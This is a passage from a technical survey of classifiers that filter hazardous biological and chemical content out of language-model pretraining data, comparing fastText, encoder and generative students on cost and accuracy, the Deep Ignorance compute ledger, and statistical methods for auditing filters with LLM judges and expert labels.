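|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | A few hundred | The whole document, as words and word pairs | Vocabulary |
| Head on a frozen encoder (110 million parameters) | 220 million, shared by all heads | Often 512 tokens, up to 8,192 | Whatever the general-purpose embedding preserves |
| Fully fine-tuned encoder (400 million) | 800 million for each student | 512 or 8,192 tokens at a time | Word order and context, adapted to the rubric |
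| Generative model (500 million) | 1 billion, plus 1 billion for each token it writes | Usually thousands of tokens | Word order and context, with several labels in one answer |

These figures count two operations per parameter and leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

### Linear word models

A fastText classifier stores a vector for every word and, in most filters, every pair of adjacent words. To score a document, it looks up the vectors *v*₁ to *vₙ* of everything it finds, averages them, and multiplies the average by learned weights *w*:

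score = σ(*w* · (*v*₁ + … + *vₙ*) / *n* + *b*)

Here *b* is a constant and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the average by *w* gives the same result as multiplying each vector by *w* and then averaging. Each word or pair therefore adds a fixed amount, divided by *n*, to the score before σ is applied, wherever it appears in the text.

The classifier could separate the two cheese sentences by giving the word pair "note whether" a low weight. That wouldn't help with a cook who "forgot if the vinegar went in first". A low weight on "whether" alone would also lower the score of useful advice such as "check whether the milk has boiled". A fastText model can learn that a document is about cheese, and often that it reads like a recipe, but not whether the recipe is complete.

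Averaging also hides short passages. If 200 words of a 10,000-word review describe a hazardous method, they make up 2 percent of the average. The developer can reduce this problem by scoring each passage separately, which adds little computation because the lookups are fast.

The main advantage of fastText is that it needs no GPU. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) compares it with a classifier that takes about 6,000 H100 GPU-hours to process 15 trillion tokens, and chooses fastText for a quality filter that runs on CPUs. Its preprocessing includes lowercasing English text and removing accents, which shrinks the vocabulary but also makes "polish" and "Polish" identical.

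A fastText classifier was the best quality filter tested in DataComp-LM, so fastText's limits don't always matter. They matter more for a hazard filter, which has to separate documents that share a vocabulary. The most natural use of fastText there may be to replace the keyword list. A list like the one in *Deep Ignorance* counts every term equally and sends any page with two matches to the next stage, while fastText could learn that some terms are much stronger evidence than others.

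### A small head on frozen embeddings

An encoder turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding tokens, then combines these vectors into one embedding for the whole text. In this design, the developer leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a small head, which converts the embedding into a score. The head may be a linear formula, as in FineWeb-Edu's student, or a small neural network.

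Word order can now affect the score, because the encoder gives "before" a different vector in each cheese sentence. But the encoder's original training determined which differences remain in the embedding. General-purpose embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so the two sentences may have nearly the same embedding. If they do, a linear head can't give them very different scores without very large weights, which would also magnify irrelevant differences.

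In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) compared this design at Amazon with a small generative model. They fine-tuned the half-billion-parameter student from *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* to label two more attributes, and trained a 73-million-parameter network to predict the same kinds of label from stored embeddings. The network was 50 times faster. The embedding encoder is about as large as the generative student, so the speedup probably comes mainly from computing the embeddings once, reading no more than 512 tokens, and generating no text.

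Overall accuracy was 7.5 percent lower with the embedding network, but the drop varied widely between attributes. It was 2.1 percent for timeliness, which measures how long a document stays useful, and 17.4 percent for document type. Varshney and colleagues attribute the pattern to the 512-token limit, since the opening paragraphs often reveal whether a page is breaking news but other attributes depend on the whole document. The comparison changed both the architecture and the amount of text, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from freezing the encoder.

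Scores on a hazard rubric probably depend on the whole document too. The first page of a paper usually identifies its subject, but the usable detail tends to be in the methods section.

### Fully fine-tuned encoders

To fine-tune an encoder fully, the developer adds a classification head and trains the head and the encoder together on the teacher's labels. Many encoders insert a special token at the start of the text, and the head computes its score from that token's final vector. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this fine-tuning as the standard second phase of building an encoder classifier, after general pretraining. Because training changes every layer, the encoder can learn to preserve a distinction that its original embedding discarded. With enough examples, it could learn that "did not note whether" removes the useful information from the cheese sentence.

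O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-large in this way for *Deep Ignorance*. In initial experiments, it outperformed the original BERT and SciBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers. The researchers give no scores, but suggest that the likely reason was ModernBERT's context window of 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for the older models. ModernBERT is also several years newer, and its large version has more than three times as many parameters as SciBERT, so the experiments can't show that the longer window was the cause. They do suggest that pretraining on scientific text did not make up for SciBERT's disadvantages.

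A longer window would probably help. O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk exceeded the threshold. A paper of 10,000 tokens needs 20 chunks with the shorter window and two with the longer one. If each chunk of a harmless paper had an independent 1 percent chance of being flagged, the longer window would reduce the share of harmless papers flagged from about 18 to 2 percent. Short chunks also make training labels less accurate, because many chunks of a hazardous paper contain nothing hazardous.

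Other developers truncate the text. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) applied a student to 6.5 billion English web documents in about 2,800 GPU-hours, using at most the first 512 tokens of each. That is reasonable for judging writing quality, since bad writing usually shows early. Documents in the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining corpus average about 1,200 tokens, so the same limit would exclude well over half the text.

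A classifier with a long context window can still be fast. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a French relative of ModernBERT that read up to 8,192 tokens and scored nearly 4 million web documents per GPU-hour. Godey and colleagues' rate works out to about 2.3 million. Differences in hardware and documents may explain part of the gap, but the newer design also saves computation because most of its layers compare each token only with nearby tokens.

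### How well fine-tuned encoders copied their judges

Godey and colleagues trained their student on 500,000 French and English documents that Llama 3.1 70B had rated low, medium or high in quality. They chose XLM-RoBERTa base, a multilingual encoder, over a stronger one because it was more efficient. On 10,000 test documents, the student matched Llama's rating for 86 percent of those rated medium, 77 percent of those rated high, and 63 percent of those rated low. Of its 1,929 errors, only 109 were between low and high. The overall F1 was 75 percent.

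Touchent and colleagues used the same encoder and judge for *Biomed-Enriched*, with labels for 400,000 paragraphs. Their student predicted several attributes at once. Its F1 was 0.854 for paragraph type, such as a study or a clinical case, and 0.805 for domain. For educational value on a scale from 1 to 5, its mean squared error was 0.245, or a typical error of about half a point. That error is harder to interpret than the F1 scores because Llama gave most paragraphs a 4, so a student that always guessed close to 4 would also have had a fairly low error.

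Huang and colleagues, at the health-technology company Doctolib, give a more detailed account of how training choices affected a student. To select medical web pages for pretraining a French encoder, they adapted FineWeb-Edu's 0-to-5 scale to medical education. Unlike Penedo and colleagues, they fine-tuned all of the student's weights. They trained it on 1 million labels from Qwen3-30B and then on 90,000 from Qwen3-235B, and tested it on another 10,000 from Qwen3-235B.

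| Head | Training labels | Rounding | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1 million | None needed | 0.56 |
| Regression | 1 million | Nearest whole number | 0.60 |
| Regression | 1 million, then 90,000 | Nearest whole number | 0.66 |
| Regression | 1 million, then 90,000 | Always down | 0.47 |
| Regression | 1 million, then 90,000 | Always up | 0.45 |

A classification head gives a separate probability for each of the six scores, and its usual loss penalises mistaking a 5 for a 4 in the same way as mistaking it for a 0. A regression head predicts one number, so it can use the order of the scores, which may be why regression did better here. O'Brien and colleagues had only two classes, so they didn't face this choice. Maini and colleagues found that classification did better when they graded harmful content, so the developer should probably try both.

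The rounding rule made more difference than the head or the second set of labels. Rounding down is the same as raising every threshold by half a point. A regression score's usefulness therefore depends on its thresholds, which a developer can adjust after training.

The student also found most of the best pages, even though it was trained with regression. It gave the top score to 57 percent of the pages that the judge had scored 5, whereas FineWeb-Edu's student did so for only one such page in 125. Top-scoring pages were about 20 times as common in the French test set as in FineWeb-Edu's, so the French student had far more examples to learn from. Fine-tuning the whole encoder may also have helped, but Huang and colleagues don't report a score for a frozen version.

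Part of the improvement from the second set of labels comes from how the student was tested. After the first stage, the student had learned only from the smaller judge, but the test measured its agreement with the larger one. Even a perfect copy of the smaller judge would have lost points wherever the two judges disagreed.

Another of their students sorted pages into 15 medical subdomains. It reached an F1 of 0.75 when trained on the first million labels and then on 490,000 from the larger judge, and 0.74 when trained on the 490,000 alone, so the first million may not have been needed. Huang and colleagues kept both stages because they worried that a student trained only on the larger judge's labels would have an unfair advantage when tested against the same judge.

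The larger judge took only about 2.7 times as much GPU time per label as the smaller one. For the educational-quality student, the 69 GPU-hours spent on the first million labels could have produced about 370,000 more labels from the larger judge. Training in two stages makes more sense when the larger judge needs much more compute per label, as it did for Wettig and colleagues, whose larger judge had about fifty times as many parameters as the smaller one.

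### Small generative models

A generative model can act as a classifier by reading the document and then writing a label. For a yes-or-no rubric, the developer can instead use the model's probability that the next token is "yes" as a soft score. Because the model writes nothing, scoring takes about as many operations as with an encoder of the same size. Essential AI's student wrote twelve attributes in about 51 tokens, but even an answer this short can take more time than its operation count suggests, because a model has to produce tokens one after another.

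Generative models process text from left to right, so in the longer cheese sentence, the model's representation of "not" cannot draw on "vinegar", which comes later. An encoder can use the words on both sides of each token. The last position in a generative model can still draw on the whole document, so the left-to-right order is not an absolute limit on what the model can learn.

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared encoders and generative models trained on the same data with the same recipe, at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Encoders were better at classification, and an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a generative model with 1 billion on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Continuing to train a generative model as an encoder did not make it as good as one trained as an encoder from the start. These results are good evidence for preferring an encoder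 at a fixed size, but MNLI uses short sentence pairs, and a hazard filter may depend more on knowledge of biology than on this kind of inference.

Most developers choose from released models rather than training matched pairs, and recent small generative models have often been trained on far more text than the available encoders. A generative student can also return several labels and the name of the category it assigns to a document, without a separate head for each. If the developer needs only one score, these features are probably not worth the additional computation.

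### One backbone for many hazards

A developer may want separate scores for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber hazards, with a threshold for each. With a frozen encoder, one pass over the corpus serves them all. Suppose the encoder has *P* parameters and produces embeddings of *d* numbers, and the corpus has *D* tokens in *N* documents. With *k* linear heads, scoring takes

2*PD* + 2*kdN* operations,

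while *k* separately fine-tuned encoders take 2*kPD*. For ten hazards, an encoder with 400 million parameters and the full 550 billion tokens of *Deep Ignorance*, the frozen design would take 1.4 percent of the training compute, the same as a single student. Ten fine-tuned encoders would take 14 percent. The ten heads account for less than a ten-millionth of the frozen design's total.

Storing the embeddings saves further computation, because a developer who revises the rubric would need new labels and a new head but wouldn't have to run the encoder again. If each embedding has 1,024 numbers of two bytes, embeddings for the 500 million documents in that corpus would fill about a terabyte. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) cites reuse as the reason for not fine-tuning the encoder. A quality filter and a hazard filter could use the same embeddings,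 so a developer who already runs one could add the other with little extra computation.

Another option is to fine-tune one encoder with several heads, as Touchent and colleagues did. This too needs only one pass, but the tasks all change the same layers and may interfere with one another. Godey and colleagues first trained their student to predict quality and subject together, partly to get both labels from one pass and partly because they hoped that learning subjects would improve the quality labels. The combined student did worse on quality than one trained on quality alone, and its subject labels weren't good enough to use. Adding a new hazard to such a student also means retraining it and scanning the corpus again.

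A compromise is to share most of the encoder and retrain only its last layer for each hazard. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this at Anthropic on a system that screens chatbot prompts (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). One retrained layer that reused the chatbot's own computations did slightly better than a separate classifier a quarter of the chatbot's size. By their illustrative figures, it added about 4 percent to the chatbot's computation, compared with 25 percent for the separate classifier. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. Linear heads added almost no computation and performed as well as a separate classifier that used 2 percent as much computation as the chatbot.

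A corpus filter would save less than this, because it would have to run the shared layers itself, while a chatbot already runs them to process each prompt. With a 24-layer encoder and one retrained layer for each of ten hazards, the work would equal about 1.4 full passes, compared with ten for ten separate encoders. All the heads would have to run during the same pass, because storing every token's intermediate vector would take far more space than storing one embedding per document.

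Full fine-tuning takes very little compute. O'Brien and colleagues trained their student with 6.08 × 10¹⁸ operations, 0.02 percent of what they used to train the language model. The main drawback of full fine-tuning is that the resulting encoder serves only the tasks it was trained for. This matters little to a developer who filters for one hazard. It also matters less when a keyword list clears most of the corpus, because several specialised encoders can then process the rest with the compute that one would need for the whole corpus.

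Fine-tuning is worthwhile if it improves the student where the general-purpose embedding is weakest, which is probably in separating dangerous papers from ordinary ones in the same field. The developer can test this by training a frozen and a fine-tuned student on the same labels, setting both to the same recall, and counting how many ordinary papers each one flags. If the counts are close, the frozen student is the better choice. The counts probably won't be close for a hazard that depends on a single temperature or the order of two steps.

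### The Deep Ignorance compute ledger

O'Brien and colleagues published the operation count for each stage of their filter. The figures below are for the version that applied the keyword list and then the student to both parts of the training data (the 500 billion tokens of web text and the final 50 billion tokens).

| Job | Operations | Share of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Judging web pages with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
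| Generating rewritten papers | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the student | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Student reads matched pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 27% |
| Student reads matched final-stage documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 100% |

The rows add up to 2.61 × 10²⁰, presumably because of rounding. The main text of *Deep Ignorance* attributes the filter's 0.83 percent of training compute to running the student alone, but the ledger shows that this figure covers the whole pipeline.

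The rewrites offer the largest possible saving in compute. The ledger's figure for them is based on Llama 3.3 70B, but Llama 3.1 8B may have written them. If it did, the rewrites took nearly nine times less compute than listed, and the whole filter took about 0.46 percent of training compute. If the 70B model wrote them, a developer could test whether a small model's rewrites train an equally good student, which might save a similar amount.

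Using a smaller student would have saved much less. Halving the student's size would have cut the total by about 16 percent and might have made the student less accurate. O'Brien and colleagues could have trained ten different students with less than half of what the rewrites took.

The keyword list saved more compute than any choice of student could have. At two operations per parameter per token, the student's compute corresponds to about 96 billion tokens, or 17 percent of the training data. The list passed on only 8 to 9 percent of documents, so these were probably about twice as long as average, which fits a rule that requires two matching terms. Without the list, the student would have had to process all 550 billion tokens, and the filter would have used about 2 percent of training compute instead of 0.83 percent. These figures exclude the list's own compute, which ran on ordinary processors.

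Dropping the student from the pretraining stage and removing every document that matched the list would have lowered the total by 0.22 percent of training compute, to 0.61 percent. But the developer would have lost all the harmless biology that the student let through.

Labelling, rewriting and training take a fixed amount of computation, while scanning takes more with every document. If the same share of text reached the student, scanning would take more computation than all the other steps combined once the corpus passed about 1.3 trillion tokens. For a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens, such as the one used to train Beam, scanning would make up about 95 percent of the filter's operations. A developer working at that scale could use many more labels without adding much to the total, and should look to reduce computation through a smaller student, a more selective first stage or a shared backbone.

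Huang and colleagues report the same pattern in GPU-hours. For their educational-quality student, labelling took 88 GPU-hours, training took 4 to 7, and scoring 21 million documents took 8. At that rate, scoring about 230 million documents would take as many GPU-hours as labelling did.

The form of the output can also greatly affect processing time. To measure how densely a document used medical terms, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a different kind of encoder, which marks each term in the text. It read only the middle 512 tokens of each document but took 92 GPU-hours to process the same 21 million documents. That was more than 11 times as long as the student that read up to 8,192 tokens and returned one score. A developer who wants a hazard filter to mark the dangerous passage, and not just flag the document, should therefore measure its speed on a sample before starting a full scan.

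## How far the student departs from its teacher

The student's agreement with its teacher measures fidelity. The teacher's agreement with gold labels shows how good the training labels were, and the student's agreement with gold labels shows how good the filter is, which is what a developer most wants to know. Developers usually report fidelity because they can measure it on held-out teacher labels, without asking an expert to read anything.

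### Three comparisons on the same documents

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents, experts judge 100 to be hazardous. The teacher flags 80 of those 100 and 40 of the harmless documents. Two students train on labels from this teacher and then judge the same 1,000 documents.

| Documents | Number | Student A flags | Student B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, and the teacher flagged them | 80 | 78 | 76 |
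| Hazardous, but the teacher missed them | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Harmless, but the teacher flagged them | 40 | 36 | 10 |
| Harmless, and the teacher passed them | 860 | 6 | 14 |

These counts give all three comparisons.

| Comparison | Same label | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student A against teacher | 98.6% | 0.94 |
| Student B against teacher | 94.0% | 0.74 |
| Teacher against gold labels | 94.0% | 0.73 |
| Student A against gold labels | 93.8% | 0.72 |
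| Student B against gold labels | 96.4% | 0.83 |

Student A disagrees with its teacher on only 14 documents and repeats nearly all of its mistakes. Student B disagrees with the teacher on 60, yet it catches more hazardous documents and raises fewer false alarms. A developer who had only the teacher's labels would therefore choose A, the student that makes more errors.

With yes-or-no labels, one of the two must be right whenever student and teacher disagree. Therefore

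student's accuracy = teacher's accuracy + share of documents where the student corrects the teacher − share where it makes a new error

Student B corrects 42 of the teacher's errors and makes 18 new ones, so its accuracy is 94.0 + 4.2 − 1.8, or 96.4 percent. An expert could find out whether student B or the teacher is more accurate by reading only the 60 documents on which they disagree, but would miss the 18 that both got wrong. Student A and the teacher disagree on only 14 documents, and both got 54 others wrong.

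The share of matching labels is a weak measure of how closely the student follows its teacher when hazardous documents are rare. Two classifiers that each flagged a random 1 percent of a corpus would agree on 98 percent of its documents. F1 against the teacher's labels and Cohen's kappa are less inflated by such chance agreement.

### Why students fail to match their teachers

A student can depart from its teacher for four reasons. It may be too small to represent the teacher's judgments. It may have seen too few labels, so that many different rules fit its training data and it learns the wrong one. It may read less of each document than the teacher did, in which case training can't recover what was in the missing text. Finally, optimisation may fail to find weights that match the teacher, even when the student is capable of it.

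Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues tested most of these explanations in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), mainly on small photographs sorted into 100 classes. The students learned from soft labels and often had the same architecture as their teachers, so in those cases they were large enough to copy them. On an easy task, recognising handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99 percent of new images once it had enough examples. On the photographs, agreement stayed below 80 percent even after the team added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set.

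Larger students still departed from their teachers. When the teacher averaged the predictions of several networks, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only 2 to 3 percentage points. More varied training images helped slightly, and the best method reached 86 percent agreement.

Stanton and colleagues then found that students often disagreed with their teachers on the images the students had trained on. One small student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79 percent of its training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83 percent after 5,000. Perfect agreement was possible, since the student could have had the same weights as the teacher. They also tried starting the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 37.5 percent of the blend, training reached almost perfect agreement, but at 25 percent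 it settled on a worse solution. They conclude that optimisation is a main reason for low fidelity.

They found the same pattern in text, using small networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The last two columns below are calculated from the others using the formula above.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Same label | Teacher's errors corrected | New errors |
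|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| Three networks | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The student trained on a single network's judgments was slightly more accurate than that network, although the two disagreed on more than one in eight reviews. Students of better teachers were less accurate than their teachers. Departing from the teacher may therefore help when a developer's judge is weak, but a developer with an excellent judge should want a close copy.

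These percentages don't carry over directly to hazard filters. Stanton and colleagues trained their students from random weights, whereas the student in a hazard filter usually starts as a pretrained encoder and is far smaller than its teacher. Their results still show that low fidelity doesn't prove a student is too small.

They also compared each student with one trained to copy a different, independent teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the first teacher's own student did. Much of the agreement between a student and its teacher can therefore come from both being right about easy cases. A developer with labels from two judges could run the same check to learn how much of a student's agreement with its judge is specific to that judge.

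A few simple tests can separate the causes of disagreement. If the student disagrees with its teacher on new documents but not on its training documents, it probably needs more labels. If it also disagrees on the training documents, the developer can try a larger student and a longer training run. Some of these disagreements may be desirable, because a good student does not reproduce random errors in its labels. An expert can check by reading a sample of the disagreements. To test for lost context, the developer can give the teacher only the text that the student receives and count how many of the teacher's labels change.

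The teacher's own consistency also limits fidelity, because no student can match all of a teacher's answers if they vary between runs on the same input. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a language model to judge the quality of generated comments, and found that the judge's kappa with human reviewers could change by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt.

### Low scores and good filters

In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers with human labels while building a corpus of Arabic web text. They trained three fastText classifiers to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia articles, from raw web pages. For the test, annotators labelled 100 pages as high or low quality, 50 from each of two text-extraction methods.

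On the noisier half, one classifier labeled 94 percent of the pages correctly but had an F1 of 0, while another labeled only 56 percent correctly and had an F1 of 21 percent. These figures fit a sample of 50 pages with three good ones, in which the first classifier rejected every page and the second accepted all three good pages and 22 others. If the three good pages had been hazardous documents, the second classifier would have caught them all and the first would have missed them all, despite its higher accuracy.

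AlOtaibi and colleagues also distilled a large judge. Qwen2.5-72B scored 100,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and an encoder fine-tuned on these scores reached an average F1 of only 0.48 across the six scores. A small language model trained on the pages the encoder selected averaged 34.7 percent on Arabic benchmarks, compared with 34.3 percent for the best fastText filter and 34.0 percent with neither filter. Those gaps are small, given that averages varied by about 0.35 points between models trained on different random subsets of the same corpus. But the low F1 clearly didn't ruin the filter. The filter kept pages scored 2 or higher, so mistaking a 4 for a 3 lowered the F1 as much as any other error but didn't change which pages were kept.

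### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

By contrast, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that the classifier with the best test score made a poor filter. They tried six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, apparently counting two versions of one prompt as two methods.

| Method | How it judges a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text |
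| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks the text against a written constitution |
| Prompted classifier, second version | The same, with a constitution about a different aspect of these weapons |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well a specialised model and an ordinary one predict the text |
| fastText | Adds up evidence from words and word pairs |
| Named entities | Measures how densely listed names and terms occur |

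The holdout-loss method uses the fact that a language model predicts familiar kinds of text more easily. The team made a "canary" model that specialised in harmful material, either by fine-tuning it on harmful documents or by putting such documents in its prompt. They labelled a document harmful if the canary predicted it much better than the ordinary model.

On generated test documents, the prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The team left the named-entity method out of this ranking because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm. Running the prompted classifier on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they tested three filters based on the fine-tuned classifier. The first used that classifier alone, the second also flagged documents by named entities, and the third added the prompted classifier as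 a second step.

They pretrained models from scratch in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. To put the results on a common scale, they measured how much of the margin above guessing survived:

relative score = (accuracy after filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing. The team wanted a low score on hazardous WMDP questions and a score near 1 on ordinary chemistry and biology, which an overly aggressive filter damaged most.

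The fine-tuned classifier alone did well. Adding named entities did not consistently improve results, possibly because the classifier already caught most documents containing the listed terms. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter worse, and the score on harmful questions rose slightly instead of falling.

The small increase could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each of their main accuracy figures, and the full gap above guessing was under 9 points, so even a useless filter might score a little above 1. Chance is a less likely explanation for the filter's failure to reduce the score. In a typical two-step filter, the large model reads only what the small one has flagged, so it can clear documents but can't catch any the small one missed. If this filter worked that way, the prompted classifier must have cleared many documents that taught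 the model hazardous facts. The team never pretrained a model on data filtered by the prompted classifier alone, so they did not compare the two classifiers directly.

The two classifiers also weren't a pure teacher and student. The small model learned from its own labelled data, and Chen and colleagues don't describe those labels as Sonnet's. The F1 scores are therefore weak evidence of how closely the small model matched Sonnet. If half the test documents were harmful and the two classifiers had error rates of about 4 and 6 percent, they could have agreed on 90 to 98 percent of the documents. The experiment is better evidence about test documents than about distillation, because a difference of 0.02 in F1 on generated text didn't predict which classifier would help in a real corpus.

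For the final filter, the team used the fine-tuned classifier alone with a threshold of 0.939. Filtering lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. This reduced the margin above guessing from 8.7 to 5.8 points, for a relative score of 0.67. If the published error margins are standard errors, filtering could have removed about 22 to 44 percent of the margin above guessing. The team found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology, though the mathematics results varied more between thresholds.

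### An audit of a released classifier

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the documents their filter had flagged, and report that these matched the information they wanted to remove. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* checked a different classifier in August 2026 and found that most of its flags were false alarms.

The encoder that Maini and colleagues released after *Safety Pretraining* scores text from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful). One team ran it on about 1.15 trillion tokens of Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, which took 579 GPU-hours. The encoder gave 4.7 percent of documents a score of 3 or more, the range the team treated as harmful. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 relabel a sample from this range.

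| Encoder's score | Share of documents | What Claude Opus 4.6 decided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | Gave 85% a lower score |
| 4 | 1.0% | Gave 98% a lower score |
| 5 | 1.0% | Gave 97.3% a lower score, including 61% that it rated 0 or 1 |

The encoder rated 975 documents severe, and Opus gave the same rating to only about 26 of them (2.7 percent). Typical false alarms were domain ownership records, lists of piracy keywords, search-engine spam, source code, and safety data sheets. Safety data sheets would be a particular problem for a chemical-weapons filter because they describe how substances can injure people in order to prevent those injuries.

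The published figures give only a range for precision at this threshold, meaning the share of flagged documents that Opus would also have rated 3 or more. Precision would be about 10 percent if every document that Opus marked down had fallen below 3, and about 38 percent if as many as possible had stayed at 3 or above. Most of the flagged documents were false alarms in either case.

No expert labelled the sample, so the encoder has been compared only with another model, Opus. Maini and colleagues trained the encoder on scores from GPT-4o-mini and counted errors on unsafe text a hundred times as heavily as errors on safe text, so a high rate of false alarms is to be expected. Some of the disagreement may also come from GPT-4o-mini and Opus applying the scale differently. Relabelling the same 975 documents with GPT-4o-mini would separate the two explanations. Labels close to Opus's would mean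 that the encoder had failed to copy its teacher, while labels close to the encoder's would mean that it had copied its teacher well and that GPT-4o-mini and Opus rate the documents differently.

The audit can't measure how many harmful documents the encoder missed, because both samples came from documents the encoder had scored 3 or higher. The second sample was 1,000 documents scored 3 or 4, and Opus rated only three of them as severe, so the encoder rarely understated the danger of documents it had flagged. But the other 95.3 percent of the corpus went unchecked. If one in a hundred of those documents were harmful, they would make up 0.95 percent of the corpus. By Opus's labels, the harmful documents above the threshold make up between 0.45 and 1.8 percent, so the encoder could be missing as many as it catches, or more.

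The audit also doesn't test the filter that Maini and colleagues themselves used, which took the higher of two scores, one from a different, smaller encoder and one from Qwen 2.5 7B. That filter may have had a different error rate on Dolma 3, but taking the higher score can only add flags, so it is unlikely to have been much more precise.

### Designing an audit

A useful audit needs documents from both sides of the threshold and some labels that don't come from another model. A developer can combine many model labels with a small number of expert ones.

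1. Divide the corpus into bands by the student's score, including several bands below the threshold, and draw random documents from each.
2. Have a judge that didn't train the student label thousands of documents in each band.
3. Have experts label a smaller random set from each band without seeing the scores or the judge's verdicts.
4. Use the expert labels to correct the judge's count in each band, then multiply by the number of documents in the band and add up the totals.

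The third step matters because a judge's raw count is biased. Two kinds of correction are common. The older one is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the formula for class-conditional noise for the true share of hazardous documents:

true share = (judge's share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

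Recall and the false-positive rate are the judge's here, not the student's.

The newer method is prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced. It uses the expert-labelled documents to measure how far off the judge's count is, then adjusts the count from the larger sample:

true share = experts' share + λ × (judge's share in the large sample − judge's share in the expert sample)

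λ controls how much the judge's labels affect the estimate, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. A poor judge can still make the original method less precise than expert labels alone. To prevent this, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) chooses λ from the data, giving a poor judge less weight.

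### A worked example

In a hypothetical corpus of 10 million documents, a student flags 200,000. The developer first wants to know the student's precision. A judge labels 10,000 of the flagged documents and calls 4,600 (46 percent) hazardous. Experts read another 500 flagged documents, which the judge also labels.

| | Judge says hazardous | Judge says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say hazardous | 180 | 20 | 200 |
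| Experts say harmless | 45 | 255 | 300 |
| Total | 225 | 275 | 500 |

The judge's recall is 180 / 200, or 90 percent, and its false-positive rate is 45 / 300, or 15 percent. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is (0.46 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 41.3 percent. With λ at 1, prediction-powered inference gives 0.40 + 0.46 − 0.45, or 41 percent.

| Method | Estimated precision | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 46.0% | ±1.0 |
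| Experts alone | 40.0% | ±4.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 41.3% | ±4.1 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 41.0% | ±3.3 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.69 | 40.7% | ±3.0 |

The judge's uncorrected figure has the narrowest margin of error and is probably wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated this problem 10,000 times with a somewhat worse judge. Intervals based on the raw count almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time.

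With the best λ, the 500 expert labels are worth about 1,040 labels without a judge. The Rogan–Gladen correction barely improves on the expert labels alone, because it uses them only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate the true share directly. Its advantage, as Lee and colleagues show, is that it stays unbiased when the expert labels come from a collection with a different share of hazardous documents, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both collections. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased under those conditions.

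The correction becomes much less useful as hazardous documents become rarer. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on hazardous and non-hazardous documents improves on expert labels alone only if its accuracy is at least 85 percent when half the documents are hazardous, 93 percent when 10 percent are, and 99 percent when 1 percent are. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when a judge's recall is not much higher than its false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

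A published example shows roughly how many expert labels this takes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs. In a test set, GPT-5.4 had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2 percent. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 1 to 9 percent. A range that wide would be useless for estimating the prevalence of a hazard that occurs in 1 percent of documents. The researchers resampled whole papers to calculate their intervals, since pairs from the same paper aren't independent. An audit of a web corpus should resample whole websites for the same reason.

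### Estimating what the student missed

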